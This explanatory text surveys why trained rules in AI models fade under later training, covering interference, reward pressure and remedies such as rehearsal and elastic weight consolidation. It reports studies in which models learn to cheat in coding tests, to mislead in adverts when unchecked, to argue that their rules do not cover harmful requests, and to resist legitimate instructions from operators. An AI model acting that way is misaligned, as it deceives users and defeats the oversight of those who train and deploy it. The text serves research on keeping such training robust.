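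Ambiguity and the preference for small changes are harder to separate. The examples that Qi and colleagues added ruled out the shallow rule "begin with a refusal", and also made the loss depend on later tokens. Either effect could explain the improvement. Documents about a rule's purpose might work through both, by making the intended rule the smaller change when the model is later trained on examples. The reversal curse is more a related case than a competing explanation, because there too training changed only what the loss measured.

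The results with documents show that trained networks can draw out the consequences of what they are taught, though they may still do so unreliably. A good test would teach a model a rule through documents that omit one of the rule's consequences, then check whether the model's actions reflect that consequence.

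## How later training removes advice

An agent that has learned advice well can still lose it, because developers often keep training the agent afterward. One cause is interference, in which training on something else changes weights that the advice depends on. This can happen even when one set of weights would satisfy both the advice and the new task. Another cause is reward pressure, in which the agent gets more reward by breaking the advice, so it has to give up either the advice or some of the reward.

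### Interference

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated interference in 1989 by training a network on simple sums, as the psychologist Robert French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. The network first learned all 17 single-digit sums that include a one, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1. They then trained it only on the 17 sums that include a two. Within five rounds, its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20%. After ten rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth it was zero.

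People also forget older material when they learn something similar, but in experiments with word pairs they forgot it gradually. French attributes the network's sudden forgetting to its shared weights.

Two weights are enough to show how this happens. Suppose the linen robot computes a score in each corridor, and takes a detour if the score is positive:

score = w₁ × corridor + w₂ × wet

Each input is 1 if it is true and 0 otherwise. The robot has learned to avoid wet corridors, with w₁ = w₂ = 0.5, which gives a wet corridor the intended score of +1. It then trains only in dry corridors, where it should go ahead and the intended score is −1. After each run, each weight changes by half the error times its input. The "wet" input is always 0, so only w₁ changes:

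| Runs in dry corridors | w₁ | w₂ | Score if dry | Score if wet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.25 | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.63 | 0.5 | −0.63 | −0.13 |
| 3 | −0.81 | 0.5 | −0.81 | −0.31 |
| Many | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

After two runs, the robot would drive straight into a wet corridor, even though it has not encountered one since the new training began. The two tasks don't conflict, because w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 2 would give the right score in both. But the errors in dry corridors never cause training to raise w₂.

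Fine-tuning on harmless data can similarly weaken behaviour that language models learned in earlier training. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened the effects of safety training in two small models, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did.

De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested two versions of Qwen3-32B that Li and colleagues had trained to avoid harmful actions in fictional scenarios. One had trained only on example answers, and the other had first trained on documents explaining the intended outlook. De la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned both on generic instructions with answers from the original Qwen model. At its worst point, the examples-only version had lost 88% of its improvement in conduct, while the version also trained on documents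 had lost 39%. They ran each test only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

Both versions also improved on a graduate-level science test during this fine-tuning, regaining ability they had lost during earlier training. A developer who tracked only general ability would have seen an improvement while the advice was gradually losing its effect.

### When breaking the advice pays

Reward pressure depends on how much an agent gains by breaking a rule and how often it gains it. Suppose a language model hides a fault in a fraction p of its car adverts. A misleading advert earns 1 more than an honest one if nobody checks it, and 4 less if somebody does. If a checker examines a fraction q of the adverts, the average advantage of misleading is:

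D = (1 − q) × 1 − q × 4 = 1 − 5q

Suppose also that a single number z controls the choice, with p = 1 / (1 + e^−z). With a learning rate of 1, a policy-gradient update changes z on average by p(1 − p)D. Repeating this update gives the following results:

| Adverts checked | D | Updates until half the adverts mislead, starting from 1% | Starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | about 110 | about 1,000 |
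| 10% | 0.5 | about 220 | about 2,000 |
| 20% | 0 | never | never |
| 30% | −0.5 | never | never |

In this example, the model keeps following the rule only if D is zero or negative. Checking 10% of the adverts doubles the time the rule lasts, but the model still loses it eventually. Thorough earlier training also delays the loss, because a model that rarely hides a fault is rarely rewarded for hiding one. Reward can gradually remove compiled rules in the same way, and shaping advice fades even when breaking it isn't rewarded.

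Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, measured this pressure in gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI. They used documents, example answers and reinforcement learning to teach it a constitution of five rules, including avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming a test. They then used further reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking one of the rules.

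In one experiment, the reward favoured answering harmful requests if they came in an unusual form. After 60 steps, the models trained on the constitution gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests in that form, compared with 82% for the original model after the same reward training. By 120 steps, their rate was almost as high as the original model's. When the researchers also rewarded the models for following the constitution on some of the other requests, the rate still reached 65%. A model trained on a constitution without the rule against harm showed a delay of about the same length, so that rule did not cause the delay by itself.

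The models retained the rule. The written reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers included an argument that their rules did not cover the request, compared with 34% for the original model. Putting the constitution in the prompt did not bring the rate of harmful answers back near its original level. By contrast, when an instruction is lost from the context, restoring the text mostly restores the behaviour.

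In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues used programming environments that rewarded cheating. On new tasks that no honest solution could pass, the original model's rate of cheating rose from 3% to 38%, and models trained on the constitution learned to cheat too. But the reward did most of its damage on tasks where breaking the rule was rewarded. On short written tasks, unlike those in the reward training, the constitution-trained models still cheated about half as often as the original model. In the first experiment, they hardly lied more on factual questions after the reward training, while the original model lied more often.

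The constitution also included two arbitrary preferences, for certain cheeses and for America. The preference for cheeses mostly survived later training, but the one for America often faded, even when the reward didn't oppose it. These results come from one model of modest size, and the rewards favoured violations far more consistently than ordinary training would.

Khursheed and colleagues suggest that trained principles lasted through reinforcement learning in some earlier studies, including Anthropic's, because the later rewards did not favour the opposite behaviour. Trained behaviour can also withstand some opposing training. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) reports that a model rewarded for beneficial traits gave worse answers about health after fine-tuning on bad health advice, but its scores on three broader tests of behaviour fell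 by only 0.07 to 0.16, less than those of the same model without the trait training. The comparison model had received no reinforcement learning at this stage, so any kind of reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

### Why reinforcement learning often forgets less

When the reward doesn't oppose a model's existing behavior, reinforcement learning tends to disturb that behavior less than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy given answers. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods by training a small language model on mathematics, science questions and using software tools, and a simulated robot arm on picking up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. They then tested the language models on six unrelated benchmarks, including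 tests of general knowledge and programming, and the robot on opening and closing drawers.

Reinforcement learning left the old abilities nearly unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the new task but weakened those abilities. In mathematics, even small gains came with a sharp loss in other abilities.

The best predictor of forgetting was how far the model's answers had moved from the old model's, measured on the new task:

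distance = average over new-task inputs x of Σ π₀(y | x) ln [π₀(y | x) / π(y | x)]

This is the KL divergence again, with π₀ as the old model, π as the new one and the sum taken over possible answers y. To study it, the researchers trained a small network to label pictures of digits as odd or even by naming any digit with the same parity. For a picture of a 4, any of 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 was correct. They measured forgetting on pictures of clothes.

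Suppose the old network gives each of the ten digits a probability of 10%. One way to become 99% accurate on even numbers is to raise each even digit to 19.8% and lower each odd one to 0.2%, which puts the new network at a distance of 1.6 from the old one. Another is to raise 0 to 98.2% and lower the other nine digits to 0.2% each, which is just as accurate but increases the distance to 3.3. Supervised fine-tuning moves the network towards the second solution if the example answers always label even numbers "0". In reinforcement learning, the network learns from its own answers, so it tends to strengthen correct answers that it already gives.

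In this small network, a curve based on the distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96), compared with 34% to 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, it accounted for 71%. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would change the small network least. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which is strong evidence that the choice of answers matters more than the training method. On science questions, training only on the model's own correct answers also preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning, while a method that used other models' right and wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning.

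This result is about interference. If the reward favours hiding faults, even the closest policy that earns the full reward will hide them. The old benchmarks also mostly tested abilities rather than obedience to a rule. A policy that changes little on average could still lose one important piece of advice, particularly if that advice applies to none of the new task's inputs.

### Loss or suppression

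When a model stops following advice, it may have lost the advice from its weights or kept it without using it. Researchers can test which by briefly retraining the model. In the late 1980s, Phil Hetherington and Mark Seidenberg found that networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very quickly, though according to French, later work showed that some forgetting is more complete.

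Fast relearning does not prove that a model kept the old material, since the retraining may teach it again. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, ruled this out by retraining a model on half of the old material and testing it on the other half. The model had learned to answer questions about 100,000 invented people, and was then trained on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, its accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. After brief retraining on half of the old questions, it answered nearly all of the other half correctly. Even at the end of the new training, retraining restored accuracy to 96%. The retraining data did not contain the tested answers, so the model must still have stored them.

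Zheng and colleagues found a similar recovery in behavior. A short fine-tuning run cut a chat model's rate of refusing harmful requests from 100% to zero, and ten examples of refusals brought it back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence that the original training survived, because refusing is a simple habit that ten examples might teach from scratch. If the original training did survive, the same ten examples should work less well on a model that never had safety training.

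Some forgetting even reverses without training on old examples. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a small language model facts, such as home towns, about two groups of invented people, drawing each group's facts from a separate list. They then trained it on new people whose facts all came from the second list. The model quickly stopped giving the right answers for the first group, partly recovered as it learned the new facts, and then slowly declined again.

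Two changes produced this pattern. Early on, training shifted the model's internal states for the old facts in the same direction, towards answers from the second list. This hid the facts without erasing what distinguished them, and the shift partly reversed once the model had learned the new facts individually. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact built up and did lasting damage. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shared shift, the early collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained.

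The same collapse occurred in OLMo 2 1B, a small model trained on real text. The model recovered by itself when the new facts were arbitrary, but not when they concerned real products, whose type gives a clue to the manufacturer. With real products, the shared shift kept helping the model guess the new answers, so training never removed it. Taking a single direction out of each weight update restored most of the old facts in both cases.

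Nobody has tested this as cleanly for rules of conduct. If the shift works the same way there, a developer who finds a lapse soon after new training may still be able to recover the advice, but the chances would fall as training continues. The models that argued away their constitution, however, could still bring up the rule but had learned to interpret it in a way that earned reward, so recovering the rule's text would not be enough.

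### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for interference is rehearsal, which mixes old examples into the new training. If the linen robot's new training also included wet corridors, its weights would move towards −1 and 2 and it would perform both tasks correctly. Rehearsal requires keeping the old examples and training on them again. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) point out that this storage grows with the number of tasks.

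Rehearsal can work very well. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) describes simple agents that learned a rule of conduct from people and then trained with reward only for finishing the task. In networks that learned only from the newest experience, the probability of breaking the rule rose from below 0.007 to 0.999. In networks that also rehearsed all their earlier experience, it stayed at or below 0.0001. But the share of rehearsal matters. In the programming experiment by Khursheed and colleagues, questions about the constitution made up about a quarter of the training, and the models cheated at least as much as they did without those questions.

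The order of training also matters. De la Fuente and Conmy wanted to teach Qwen3-32B good conduct without damaging its general ability. When they mixed the model's own answers to ordinary requests into the training from the start, it kept most of its ability and the new conduct. Adding those answers only afterwards restored its ability but eroded the conduct.

Developers can penalise changes to the model instead of storing examples. For the robot, the loss could be half the squared error in dry corridors plus λ/2 times the squared change in each weight. If λ is below 0.5, the robot still loses the advice about wet corridors, and if λ is above 2, it never learns to go ahead in dry ones. At λ = 1 it learns to go ahead in dry corridors and keeps the advice about wet ones, but its scores are only 0.25 and −0.25 instead of the intended 1 and −1. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found the same difficulty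 in a larger network, where an equal penalty on every weight left too little freedom to learn the new task.

Their solution, elastic weight consolidation, holds important weights more firmly than others:

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts. Fᵢ estimates how sharply the old task's loss would rise if that weight moved. The robot's two weights are equally important in wet corridors, so the formula works no better there than an equal penalty. It penalizes each weight separately, so it doesn't account for the fact that a higher w₂ could make up for a lower w₁. The formula does help if the robot has a third input, "dry", whose weight starts at 0. This weight has no effect in wet corridors, so its F is zero and training can set it to −1.5 without a penalty. Dry corridors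 then score −1, and wet ones still score +1.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the penalty on sets of ten Atari games, with training that moved from one game to another. Agents without the penalty never learned to play more than one game, while agents with it learned several. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) published a replication under the same title, using the task of classifying images of handwritten digits. They found that the penalty greatly reduced forgetting but made learning new tasks slightly worse.

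A cruder option is to freeze part of the network. Zheng and colleagues froze the layers nearest the input, which raised accuracy on old questions after new training from 11% to 44%. The other methods they tried that didn't use stored data reached at most 22%.

Designers can also keep each task or piece of advice in its own module, either a separate network or a set of extra weights. Later training can't change a frozen module, though it can override the module's effect. A person can also remove a module, as with the small sets of weights that C3PO trains for each sentence of feedback. But storage grows with every module, and something has to decide which one applies. Advice in separate weights may also generalise less well to new cases. French reports that early methods for reducing the overlap between what a network stores often made it worse at generalising.

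### Protecting mistakes

The underlying difficulty, known as the stability–plasticity problem, is that a system has to respond to new information without losing what it already knows. A method that protects a good rule will usually protect a bad one as well. In elastic weight consolidation, F measures how much a weight matters to past behaviour, whether or not that behaviour was right. If the linen robot's hospital lays flooring that is safe when wet, the same penalty that preserved the detour rule will make the robot slower to learn the exception.

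In *Alignment by Socialization*, agents trained for 2,000 rounds on rewards for task completion alone, then learned from people for 20,000 rounds. Those that rehearsed everything still broke the rule about 10% of the time. The early rounds made up about 9% of their training, so these agents were still rehearsing the bad conduct roughly as often as it had occurred.

Trained behaviour can be too fragile and too rigid in the same model. According to *Alignment Inertia* (2026), fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety behaviour, yet some of the model's decisions resist a legitimate instruction from the organisation using it. In some conditions, fine-tuning made this resistance worse.

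The remedies differ in how easily a person can undo a mistake. With rehearsal, someone can find the examples that teach the wrong rule and delete or relabel them before the next round of training. Removing a separate module is easier still, provided it holds only the mistaken advice and the other weights haven't absorbed it. A penalty on the weights is the hardest to adjust, because no entry in F corresponds to a particular rule. Developers can lower λ to let the network unlearn the mistake, but that also reduces protection for everything else it has learned.
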